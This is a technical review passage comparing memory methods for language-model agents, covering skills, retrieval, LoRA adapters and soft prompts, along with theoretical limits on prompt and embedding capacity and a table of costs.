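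Feedback seems essential. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks, and skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Three of these agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower when they wrote their own skills before attempting a task than when they had no skills. Some of these skills were wrong but stated confidently, the agents never found others, and writing them took effort away from the task. On 83 SkillsBench tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, *Skill∞* (2026) reports 60.7% with skills that a program had repeatedly improved, 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with no skills.

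Learning from experience doesn't guarantee a useful skill either. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had five models write skills from records of agents' attempts, then gave the skills back to the agents. The skills helped in 75% of the pairings of writer, agent and type of task, and hurt in most of the rest. GPT-5.4 picked the better of two skills from the text alone only 46.4% of the time, and 15.8% of the time when the difference in usefulness was largest. In the pair the researchers examined closely, the better skill named a specific cause of failure and its remedy, while the worse one gave general advice about procedure.

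## Eleven memory designs compared, and where trained weights do better

Tu compared one store of lessons with one kind of training on a robot's reaching tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, compared eleven memory methods using the same prompts, questions and frozen models, so that only the memory changed. They used three open models (Qwen3-8B, a compressed Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks, and recorded 26 measures of quality and efficiency. Of the 52 earlier memory systems they surveyed, half had been tested on only one benchmark, with no measure of efficiency.

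The eleven methods belong to seven families:

- Flat index. The system stores every entry as it is and searches by embedding or by keyword (two methods).
- Text record. A model writes a one-sentence summary of each page, and later reads all the summaries to decide which pages to open.
- Structural store. One method writes notes, links related ones and rewrites old notes when new information arrives. The other builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them, and searches it together with the original passages.
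- Hierarchical store. Software groups similar entries, a model summarises each group, and the process repeats until there is a tree of four levels.
- Refinement. A model turns past attempts into reusable advice. One method retrieves the single most relevant strategy, and the other puts its whole collection of skills in the prompt.
- Weights. A model turns the material into questions and answers, and a rank-8 LoRA adapter trains on them.
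- Activation. One method puts the entire history in the prompt. The other groups a conversation into episodes, keeps a quarter of each and loads the best match.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the summaries and notes and judges the answers to the question-answering benchmarks. The study does not include trained caches or soft prompts.

### The ranking depends on the task

LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations, and ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a text simulation. For ALFWorld, every method started with the same 200 past attempts, half of which had failed. The time per question is the total time for the LoCoMo run, including building the store, divided by the number of questions.

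| Method | LoCoMo, Qwen3-8B, % correct | Seconds per question | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B, % | ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 5.7 | 22.4 |
| Keyword search | 47.0 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Embedding search | 56.1 | 0.77 | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| Page summaries | 56.2 | 4.18 | 5.2 | 26.9 |
| Linked notes | 54.5 | 6.36 | 7.5 | 26.9 |
| Graph | 64.8 | 27.84 | 9.0 | 23.1 |
| Summary tree | 55.6 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
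| Retrieved strategies | – | – | 7.5 | 32.1 |
| Skill collection | 50.9 | 3.03 | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| LoRA adapter | 37.9 | 1.76 | 3.0 | 29.9 |
| Whole history in prompt | 58.9 | 4.55 | – | – |
| Matched episodes | 30.7 | 2.03 | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The graph store answers the most LoCoMo questions correctly but takes about 84 times as long as keyword search. It would still be slow per question if it were asked more of them, because about three-quarters of its time is spent answering rather than building the graph.

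The graph leads when GPT-4o-mini judges the answers, but keyword search beats it on exact match with the reference answer, by 28.3% to 19.6%, and on word overlap. Exact match marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently, so GPT-4o-mini's marks are probably more accurate. However, GPT-4o-mini also built the graph, and the three other models that rechecked a sample of its marks were from OpenAI too.

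Putting the whole history in the prompt worked well when it fit. LoCoMo conversations run to about 30,000 tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 66.9% with the full text, just behind its 68.3% with the graph. On histories of about 355,000 tokens, the software had to cut the oldest text, and Qwen3-8B scored 12.0% with what remained, compared with 48.0% using keyword search and 53.7% using the graph.

The order is very different on ALFWorld. With Qwen3-32B, retrieved strategies came first and the LoRA adapter second, while the graph did barely better than no memory. With Qwen3-8B, the adapter came last, and matched episodes, the worst method on LoCoMo, came first. Small gaps mean little with 134 tasks. The strategies' lead over keyword search is 14 tasks (p = 0.016), but their lead over the adapter is only three tasks. The 5.7% baseline for Qwen3-8B must contain an error, because seven successes out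 of 134 make 5.2% and eight make 6.0%.

On the fourth benchmark, a set of 148 hard programming problems, plain retrieval by keyword search raised every model's score by 2 to 5 points over no memory, perhaps because the model can copy from a working solution to a related problem. The adapter scored slightly below no memory on both models that could use it.

Since the best method varies by question, software could choose one for each. On LoCoMo with Qwen3-8B, a perfect chooser would reach 93%, but this overstates the possible gain because one of the ten methods will sometimes be right by luck. The best real chooser, which predicts from the question's embedding whether each method will succeed, scored 67.1%, compared with 64.8% for always using the graph. That gain disappeared on questions from conversations outside the chooser's training data.

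### Retrieving more entries

Huang and colleagues also varied how many entries a method retrieves at a time. On LoCoMo, all four methods they tried scored higher with 20 entries than with one. On ALFWorld, four of five methods scored lower with five entries than with one. Retrieved strategies lost about seven points, and keyword and embedding search did worse than using no memory.

Their explanation is that retrieved text takes attention away from the rest of the prompt, because, as in the TokenMem study, everything in a prompt shares a fixed amount of attention. If the rest of the prompt gets 89% of the attention with one retrieved entry, it gets only 62% with five entries that match equally well. This does no harm if the retrieved text contains the answer, as it does for a question about a past conversation. But an agent in a simulated kitchen has to attend to the room description and the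 list of permitted actions, which lose attention as more text is retrieved.

To test this, they measured how Qwen3-8B distributed its attention as it wrote its replies. On LoCoMo, the retrieved text's share rose from 5% to 66% as the number of entries grew, while the share for the rest of the task material fell from 34% to 10%. On ALFWorld, the retrieved text's share rose from 34% to 44%, but the share for the task material fell only from 19% to 17%. That two-point fall is small to account for the seven-point drop, which was measured on a different model, Qwen3-32B. Past attempts could also mislead an agent by describing different rooms and objects, no matter how much attention it gives the current room. Whichever explanation is right, a system that answers questions should probably retrieve more entries than a system that has to act.

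### What one adapter recipe leaves out

Two of the eleven methods are approximations. The original skill-collection system used a trained controller to pick a skill for each question, and the original episode method edited the KV cache directly. Huang and colleagues replaced the controller with a prompt containing every skill, and the cache edits with ordinary text that the model rereads. Poor scores for these two methods therefore aren't evidence against the originals.

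All three models are also small by current standards, and they rarely succeed at ALFWorld. In the MemCredit study, a frozen agent using ordinary keyword search over its memories completed about two-thirds of 134 ALFWorld tasks. A stronger model might cope better with irrelevant text.

The main caveat in comparing external memory with fine-tuning is that a single recipe represents all weight training, and results depend heavily on the recipe. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on lists of invented names and phone numbers, and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". The lists ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Higher-rank adapters remembered more, and at any fixed rank recall fell once the list grew too long, with low ranks failing first. A rank-8 adapter may have been too small for a LoCoMo conversation, although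 a conversation has far fewer facts per token than a phone list.

The training text matters as well. Back and colleagues tested adapters with questions about 15 recent research papers, and a judge model marked the answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter trained on the papers' own text scored 3.2. One trained on generated questions and answers scored 5.9, and adding summaries, rewritten versions and the original text raised the score to 6.8. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 4.6 to 5.4 and then 5.6. Training on questions and answers from GPT-4.1 also worked better than training on ones from Llama-3.1-8B.

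Small adapters store the most per trained weight, so an obvious design is to divide the material among many of them. On a phone list of 64,000 tokens, a set of small adapters stayed accurate, while a single adapter with the same total number of weights ran out of capacity. The set also did better than putting the full list in the prompt. But this test always loaded the right adapter. With one adapter per paper, scores fell sharply when an embedding search had to choose which one to load, and could drop below those of a single adapter trained on all the papers. Libraries of soft prompts have the same problem.

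### Remembering a text word for word

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, measured how well an adapter can reproduce a text exactly. They found that the drop in average loss during training closely follows a formula:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the adapter's rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the model and data. Higher rank lowers the loss, but longer text makes the loss harder to reduce. The formula explains at least 98% of the variation in every reported setting, but the analysis excludes all runs that ended with an average loss of 0.69 or less. It therefore describes adapters that have only partly learned a text, and can't be used to predict what rank gives perfect recall.

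The cutoff is 0.69 because that is approximately the loss at a probability of 0.5 (−ln 0.5). A model that always picks the most probable token is certain to pick the correct one if its probability is above 0.5, because no other token can be as probable.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the model gets every token right. Suppose an adapter has learned a text of 200 tokens and gives 199 of them a probability of 0.99. At the remaining position, it gives the correct token 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6. The average loss is only 0.016, but the model will write the wrong token, and the tokens after it may also be wrong because the model continues from its mistake. In the experiments, some adapters had an average loss close to zero and still got almost no tokens right.

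Xu and colleagues therefore changed the training to concentrate on tokens that were still below the threshold. With Qwen3-8B at rank 64, the share of correct tokens in a long text rose from 40.2% to 93.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B at rank 32, exact recall of phone numbers rose from 47.0% to 96.1%. The adapter size and the material were the same before and after each change, so a poor result from one training method is weak evidence of how much the weights could hold.

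### Style, and facts that are missing

Some kinds of knowledge seem to suit weights better than text. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared a separate LoRA adapter for each user with a search over the same user's history, mostly on the frozen Qwen3-4B. The style test measured the probability the model assigned to an author's real next words. Across 50 authors of short fiction, the adapter made each token about 1.6 times as probable as it was without any history, while retrieval made it about 1.06 times as probable. The adapter did better for all 50 authors. A few passages in the prompt evidently do little to change how a model writes.

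The test of facts used 50 invented users, each with a 30-turn chat history. Half of the 600 questions were about something in the history. The other half were about something missing from it, and the right answer was that the user had never mentioned it.

| Method | Fact is in the history, % correct | Fact is missing, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to say when nothing relevant turns up | 35.3 | 99.0 |
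| LoRA adapter | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| LoRA adapter, with the same instruction | 70.7 | 53.3 |

The adapter recalls more of what the user did say, but it invents answers to most questions about things the user never said. (Deng's introduction gives the adapter's recall as 56.3%, not 73.7%.) Retrieval scored 99.0% on questions about things the user never said, but a system that always answered "we have not discussed that" would score 100%. Retrieval gave that answer far too often, missing nearly two-thirds of the facts that were there. Over all the questions, retrieval got about 67% right and the adapter with the instruction about 62%, a much smaller gap than the last column suggests. Still, inventing a peanut allergy is more dangerous than forgetting a user's home town, and retrieval's mistakes are easier to tolerate in a medical or legal setting.

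The advantage in style also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter's lead over retrieval disappeared, while its disadvantage on missing facts grew from 46 to 79 points with the same instruction. Deng suggests Llama's heavier training as an assistant is the cause, but the two models also differ in size and maker, so the comparison can't confirm this.

In a test on real data, predicting a user's product ratings, the adapter scored 31.5%, while always guessing the most common rating scored 59.5%. Deng reports that restricting the model's output to the digits 1 to 5 raised the adapter's score to 100%, and concludes that the model had only failed to follow the answer format. But Deng counted only 20.5% of the answers as wrongly formatted, so correcting them could have raised the score to about 52% at most. The 100% probably comes from a change in the test or a leak of the answers.

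### Predicting what an environment will do

Retrieval has usually done better than trained weights on tests of factual knowledge. Ovadia and colleagues found this in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), and later studies of factual questions have mostly agreed. In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that trained weights did better for knowledge of how an environment responds to actions.

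A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. In tests by Ashok and colleagues, a frozen agent proposes five actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result it rates highest. The world model is a language model that was either fine-tuned on recorded moves or given the five most similar recorded moves in its prompt. They tried four language models in five environments: ALFWorld, TextWorld, a simulated online shop, a negotiation, and Chameleon, a word game in which one player is bluffing.

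The agent earned more with the fine-tuned world model than with retrieval in 15 of the 20 settings. In nine of those, the difference was 0.04 or less, on a scale where perfect predictions earn 1. The advantage was clearest in the online shop, where three of the four models did better by 0.18 to 0.25. In Chameleon, the agent earned more with retrieval for every model. The results may differ because a shop page responds to a click in much the same way every time, so many examples teach the same few rules, while the other players' words in Chameleon depend on that round's secret word.

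Retrieval needed much less data than fine-tuning. In TextWorld and the negotiation, it came close to its best score with only 40 recorded moves, then levelled off or got slightly worse. Fine-tuning scored almost nothing until it had about 80 moves, then kept improving as the data grew, in tests of up to 2,560 moves.

The main comparison may also understate how well retrieval works, because it used a simple search that joined the situation and the action into one piece of text and looked for similar pieces. The five moves it retrieved included the most useful of the 20 nearest for the prediction at most 70% of the time. Searching for similar situations first and then ranking those by similarity of action raised the reward in TextWorld from 6.5 to 12.6. Fine-tuning had led there by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the better search might well have reversed that result.

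The best system combined retrieval with fine-tuning. Ashok and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on prompts containing moves retrieved only from other episodes, so that the model couldn't copy the answer from a neighbouring step. This hybrid was best in 17 of the 20 settings and earned 77% of the reward available with perfect predictions, compared with 60% for the next best method.

### Sorting experience before storing it

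Wu and colleagues, whose phone agents learned button locations better in the weights and procedures better in the prompt, also tested what happens when each kind of item goes where it works best. These are success rates on unfamiliar tasks on a simulated phone, averaged over three models:

| What happens to the agent's past experience | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2 |
| Fine-tuning on whole successful attempts | 19.8 |
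| Retrieval of one similar whole attempt | 18.1 |
| All four kinds of item in the weights | 28.0 |
| All four kinds of item in the prompt | 28.5 |
| Each kind in its better place | 33.2 |
| Each kind in its worse place | 24.3 |

Storing each kind of item where it worked better, in the weights or in the prompt, raised success by 14 points. Splitting the attempts into items and storing them all in one place, whether the weights or the prompt, raised it by about nine points, and storing each kind in its worse place raised it by only about five. Comparisons that store whole attempts may therefore find little difference between weights and prompt because neither uses whole attempts well.

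Wu and colleagues fitted a rule that assigns each kind of item to the weights or the prompt, based on how often it recurs in unrelated tasks and how much its usefulness depends on the current screen. The rule was right in all 24 cases on a family of models it had not been fitted to, but each kind of item had the same better place in every family, so copying the results from the other families would have done as well. A harder test took two kinds of item, lessons and facts about what must be true before an action works, and split each into a more frequent and a less frequent half. For all three models, the more frequent half did better in the weights and the less frequent half did better in the prompt, as the rule predicted.

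For procedures, training on all the samples raised success by only 0.9 points. Training on just the agent's own successful runs raised it by 0.6 points, so the agent mainly got more reliable at things it could already do.

Storing the same knowledge in both trained weights and notes can also hurt performance when that knowledge changes. Wu and colleagues trained agents on one version of a set of apps, then gave them notes about a newer version. On the new version, notes alone raised success by 3.3 points, and the outdated training alone lowered it by 8.4. Agents with both scored 2.7 to 12.7 points below those with notes alone, and where the two versions called for different actions, they often took an action that matched neither. A hybrid system therefore needs a way to retrain or remove the adapter when the apps change, because correcting the notes is not enough.

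## How much a prompt or an embedding can hold

The average soft prompt in the SoftPrompt study has 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, they come to 114,688 bits, or about 14 KB, and no training method can fit in more. A frozen model can therefore show at most 2^114,688 different behaviours with prompts of that size. This limits the number of behaviours, but not how complicated each one is. If a model can already translate into both French and German, one bit is enough to choose the language.

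The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for text. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A soft token of 4,096 numbers could carry 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 3,900 tokens, or several pages, of text. It is harder to establish whether a transformer can read that much back. Some proofs show what a suitable transformer could do with a prompt, and others establish limits that apply to every transformer.

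### Any function, given the right transformer

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, for any permitted error, a single fixed transformer can come within that error of every function in a certain class, given a different prompt for each function. These functions turn one sequence of vectors into another of the same length, with every number between 0 and 1. They are also Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

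The proof rounds everything to a grid. Suppose the input and output are single numbers, each rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A function is then a table with four rows, and each row can hold any of four answers, so there are 4^4 = 256 tables. A prompt of four numbers from the same grid also has 256 possible values, one for each table. Wang and colleagues build a transformer that uses the prompt to pick the table and the input to pick the row.

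In this construction, the prompt has as many numbers as all the table's answers combined, so it is always long enough to write out every answer in full. With ten grid values and two numbers in each input and output, the table has 100 answers of two numbers each, and the prompt needs 200 numbers. The prompt's length grows exponentially with the size of the input.

Later proofs used smaller transformers. The one in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has one attention layer with a single head and two extremely wide feed-forward layers, but the prompt is just as long as before. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) puts realistic sizes into the formula for prompt length. It takes two examples of two vectors each, with 768 numbers per vector as in Google's language model BERT, and allows an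 error about as large as the longest BERT embedding. The formula then gives about 10^641 prompt tokens. (The paper prints 10^(10^640), which seems to be a slip.) Hu and colleagues call the formula a lower bound on the prompt length that memorisation requires, but their theorem shows only that this length is enough.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Bibi and Torr, 2024) shows that prefix tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. For functions on whole sequences, the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens by putting a specially designed function into the first feed-forward layer. *Ask, and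 it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt, which acts as its program.

All of these proofs use weights chosen to suit the argument, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to arrive at them. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, avoid this objection by using a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights. For almost every draw of those weights, they can find a soft prompt that turns attention into a weighted average over known examples. An example at distance D from the new input gets a weight proportional to e^(−D²/2h²), where h controls how fast the weight falls off. kNN-LM weights its neighbours in much the same way. Each prompt token holds one example and is computed by solving a set of linear equations, without gradient descent.

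This kind of prompt has to be long if the inputs vary in many independent ways. For Lipschitz functions, Hsu and Lai's bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2+v)), where n is the number of prompt tokens and v is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many tokens if v is 2, 32 times if v is 8, and about 2,000 times if v is 20. The prompt vectors in the construction also get longer as n grows.

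### A limit for every transformer

Meyer and colleagues ask how many answers a prompt can make an arbitrary transformer memorise. The prompt should make the model give a chosen answer to each of k inputs. The prompt has m_p tokens and each answer has m tokens, and every token is a vector of d numbers. They assume that each vector has norm at most r and that the transformer is Lipschitz, so changing the prompt changes the output by at most L times as much. An answer counts as correct if it is within ε of the target.

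The proof compares two counts:

1. The space of possible answers has room for (r/3ε)^(dmk) lists of k answers that are clearly different from each other.
2. About (3Lr/ε)^(d·m_p) small balls are enough to cover the space of possible prompts. The balls are so small that all the prompts inside one of them give nearly the same answers.
3. Each ball can therefore account for only one list. If there are more lists than balls, no prompt can produce the remaining lists.

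The lists outnumber the balls once m·k is greater than m_p · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε). (The theorem in the main text leaves out the m, but the proof includes it.) Past that point, the share of lists that any prompt can reach is at most

[ (3Lr/ε)^(m_p) / (r/3ε)^(mk) ]^d

Suppose r is 30, ε is 1 and L is 100,000, which is about the value that a formula cited by Meyer and colleagues gives for one attention layer reading 1,000 tokens, if its matrices have norm 1. Each prompt token can then fix at most about 7 answer tokens, so a prompt of 100 tokens might fix 69 answers of ten tokens each. With vectors of 768 numbers, the same prompt can reach at most about one in 10^3,500 of the possible lists of 70 answers. Twelve such layers would raise the limit to about 62 answer tokens per prompt token, because L multiplies from layer to layer.

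Both assumptions are necessary. If vectors could have any length, there would be no limit to the number of clearly different prompts. If the transformer were not Lipschitz, it could give completely different answers to two prompts that differ only in the fiftieth decimal place, so a single number could encode a very large amount of text.

The universality proofs are consistent with this limit because they fix the permitted error first and then choose a transformer and a prompt length to match, whereas Meyer and colleagues fix the transformer and add examples until the prompt fails. Wang and colleagues' prompt is also exactly as long as the list of answers, so its length grows in proportion to the number of examples, which the limit allows.

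A prompt that lists the examples as text also grows in proportion to their number. Meyer and colleagues conclude that a trained soft prompt can improve on text by at most a constant factor, but by the bit count that constant could be in the thousands.

Their other main theorem caps how many examples a prompt can hold, however long it is. Attention takes averages, so a very long prompt affects the output only through the mixture of vectors it contains, and at any given precision there are only finitely many distinguishable mixtures. The cap is roughly (2Lr)^d examples, which is more than 10^1,300 with r at 30 and d at 768, even if L is only 1. That is too large to explain why models make mistakes with prompts of 100,000 tokens, although Meyer and colleagues present the result as the first formal proof of why language models get worse with long prompts.

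### Two examples that one layer can't learn

A prompt for a single-layer model can fail to fit even two examples. Wang and colleagues consider pairs of inputs that end in the same token but need different outputs at that token. They prove that, for one attention head and under mild conditions, there are pairs like this that no prompt of any length can fit.

The final token's attention output is a weighted average of a vector from the input and a vector from the prompt. The input vector is a₁ in the first example and a₂ in the second. The prompt vector p is the same in both, because the prompt and the final token are the same. The two outputs are therefore λ₁a₁ + (1 − λ₁)p and λ₂a₂ + (1 − λ₂)p, with λ₁ and λ₂ between 0 and 1. Suppose a₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a₂ is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the correct answers require outputs of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The first example needs a p whose third entry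 is positive, and the second needs a p whose third entry is zero. A longer prompt can change p, but no p satisfies both.

Counting the free parameters shows that this is the usual case. The prompt affects the two outputs only through the two weights and the vector p, which has d entries. That gives d + 2 free parameters to match 2d target values, or 770 for 1,536 when d = 768. Meyer and colleagues drop most of the conditions and allow several heads, although their proof for h heads uses h + 1 inputs. They describe the reachable outputs as "more or less a hyperplane", a flat slice with zero volume in the surrounding space.

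Wang and colleagues tested this on three small datasets built the same way. Adding prompt tokens stopped reducing the error beyond a certain length, but training the feed-forward layer, either fully or with a rank-2 LoRA, brought it almost to zero. The feed-forward layer receives different vectors for the two examples and can learn to treat them differently.

The argument doesn't extend to deeper models. By the second layer, the final token's vector already contains information from the rest of its input, so its queries differ between the two examples and can retrieve different information from the same prompt. Wang and colleagues have a result for several layers, but it requires every layer to shrink differences between inputs, and it depends on the norm of the prompt vectors. When they trained a soft prompt on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, its norm kept growing until the loss levelled off,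 so training may get around such limits by increasing the norm.

### More examples than tokens

Wang and Lin (2025) prove in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* that a transformer of constant size can memorise n examples with a prompt of about √(nN) tokens, where N is the sequence length. This seems to beat the linear limit. With sequences of 100 tokens, a million examples would need about 10,000 prompt tokens, or one for every 100 examples.

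The prompt can grow more slowly than the number of examples only if each token carries more bits. If each answer is an arbitrary yes or no, a million examples contain a million bits, so each of the 10,000 tokens must carry at least 100 bits. With 100 million examples, the prompt has 100,000 tokens and each must carry at least 1,000 bits. Since the vectors don't get larger, their numbers need more decimal places, and the model has to respond to smaller differences between them. This requires a larger L, which Meyer and colleagues hold fixed, so both results can be true.

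Wang and Lin also show that the prompt can be shorter if the model generates more tokens before it answers, presumably because the extra steps help it extract the information stored in the prompt vectors. In their experiments, trained prompts made transformers with random, untrained weights memorise small datasets.

### Prompts made of ordinary words

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of text tokens. A text prompt can't be adjusted by small steps, so finding a good one means searching through combinations of tokens. They prove that deciding whether a good enough prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even for a task with only one question and answer. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a transformer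 and a task, so that finding the prompt solves the puzzle. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out programs that usually find a decent prompt.

Yu and colleagues also examine prompts much shorter or much longer than the answer. A short prompt may strongly affect the start of a long answer, but its influence fades as the answer grows, and the average loss per token is almost the same as without the prompt. With a very long prompt, the question's share of the attention shrinks towards zero, and the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. If ten such questions have ten different answers, the average loss can't fall much below ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the loss from guessing among the ten answers.

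The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens, which depends on the transformer and could be enormous. Qwen3-8B answers most questions correctly with a whole patient record in its prompt, so a record is well short of that length. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, but they prove only for certain transformers that this avoids both problems.

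They also ask how many examples it takes to be sure that a prompt which works on them will work in general. For a prompt of up to P tokens from a vocabulary of T, tested on N examples, the gap between its success rate on the examples and its true success rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

( √(8P·ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5·ln(1/δ)) ) / √N

For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 150,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95% certainty takes nearly a million examples. People get by with far fewer because the bound has to cover every possible prompt, including gibberish that happens to fit the examples. A sensible instruction written by a person is much less likely to fit by luck. Gradient descent doesn't favour sensible prompts, which may be one reason why soft prompts that looked good on ten images did much worse on the test images.

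### What trained memories achieve

These theorems give either what an ideal transformer could do or a limit that a real one can't exceed, so they don't show how much a prompt found by gradient descent stores in a model such as Qwen or Llama. Trained memories seem to store far less than the limit allows. The cartridge for the Kalamang grammar book takes up about 8,900 bits per token of text, while the text needs at most 17, so the cartridge is some 500 times larger than the book. It is small only compared with the book's full KV cache. The cartridge has plenty of bits, but there are too few ways to arrange them so that the frozen model can use them.

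*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization* (2025) similarly reports that language models memorise less of their training data when researchers tune a small prompt than when they tune the weights. This makes prompt tuning worse for storing facts but better for keeping training data private.

### Which documents a search can return

Embeddings used for search have another kind of limit. The number of dimensions limits which combinations of documents can come out on top together.

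Consider a search that returns the two best matches from four documents, each represented by a vector of two numbers and placed on a circle at north, east, south and west. A question that points north-east returns the north and east documents. No question can return only north and south, because east or west always scores at least as high as one of them. Moving the points around the circle doesn't help, since two of the six pairs always lie opposite each other. With three dimensions, the documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each pair has a question that returns it.

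Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into a general bound. Suppose there are n documents, and every possible set of k documents should be the top result for some question, with a score at least 2γ above all the others. The number of dimensions d then has to be at least

log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is a packing argument, like that of Meyer and colleagues. Questions that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many of them. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the minimum dimensions are:

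| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, so the bound rules out only very large sets. The bound also depends on the margin. If documents lie on a suitable curve in four dimensions, such as (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), then for every pair there is a question for which those two score higher than all the rest, however many documents there are. But the margin shrinks towards zero as the collection grows, and rounding errors or noise would soon exceed it.

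Weller and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the vectors directly, without an embedding model, until every pair of documents was the top result for some question. They added documents until this failed. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem requires only 4. Extrapolating from these small tests, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million. Since four dimensions are enough without a margin, these figures measure what gradient descent can find rather than what is geometrically possible.

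Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 questions have the form "Who likes apples?", and exactly two documents answer each one. The answers cover nearly every possible pair from the same 46 documents. Embedding models from 2025, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to include even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. When the researchers kept only those 46 documents, the best models still found less than 60% of the right ones in their top two results.

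LIMIT is a hard test for these models but weak evidence for the theorem, because vectors adjusted directly needed only 12 dimensions to handle all 46 documents. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses. Training a model on similar questions raised the share of right documents in its top ten only from almost nothing to 2.8%, so unfamiliar material wasn't the main problem. One probable cause is that a model has to compress a long list of a person's likes into one vector without knowing which ones a question will ask about.

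Other kinds of search did better. Keyword search scored almost perfectly. But when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by 89%, while a Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in one prompt with the text of all 46 documents.

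## Compute, storage and data costs against fine-tuning

Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer every question about Weller and colleagues' 46 documents because all of them were in its prompt, but someone has to pay for the model to process that text. A memory outside the prompt takes data and compute to build, storage to keep, and more compute each time it is queried. A method can need little of one of these and a lot of another.

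The table gives typical figures. The soft-prompt row comes from the SoftPrompt paper, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026). The text-retrieval prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing* as of September 2026. Wyse (2026), an online directory, lists the April prices of Together AI, a company that rents out chips and trains adapters for customers. The soft prompt, trained cache, LoRA and full fine-tuning rows are for models with about 8 billion weights.

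| Method | Building | Storage | Extra work per query | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Median 2 GPU-hours per training run | 18–50 KB | 1–3 tokens | Ten labelled images |
| Trained cache for one document | 4 H100-hours, about $14 | 0.05–1 GB | Attention to as many as 8,192 stored positions | The document, plus questions the model writes |
| Nearest-neighbour datastore, 103 million tokens | One reading of the text | About 200 GB uncompressed | A search for every generated token | Unlabelled text |
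| Text retrieval | $0.02–0.13 per million tokens embedded | $0.10 per GB per day | One search ($0.0025) and the retrieved tokens | Unlabelled documents |
| LoRA, rank 64 | From $0.48 per million training tokens | 666 MB | None if merged, about 2% if separate | Labelled or synthetic examples |
| Full fine-tuning | As many training tokens as LoRA, but far more memory | 16 GB | None | Labelled or synthetic examples |

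### Few trained numbers, but a full backward pass

SoftPrompt trains 24,000 times fewer parameters than the LoRA adapter it tied with, but its training steps don't take thousands of times less compute.

Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which gives y = Wx and takes about 16.8 million multiplications. Training then works backwards from the loss. By the time it reaches this layer, the software knows how the loss changes with each entry of y. Call that vector g. From it the software computes:

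- Wᵀg, which is how the loss changes with x. The layer below needs this to continue the calculation.
- gxᵀ, which is how the loss changes with each weight in W. The software needs this only if it is going to update W.

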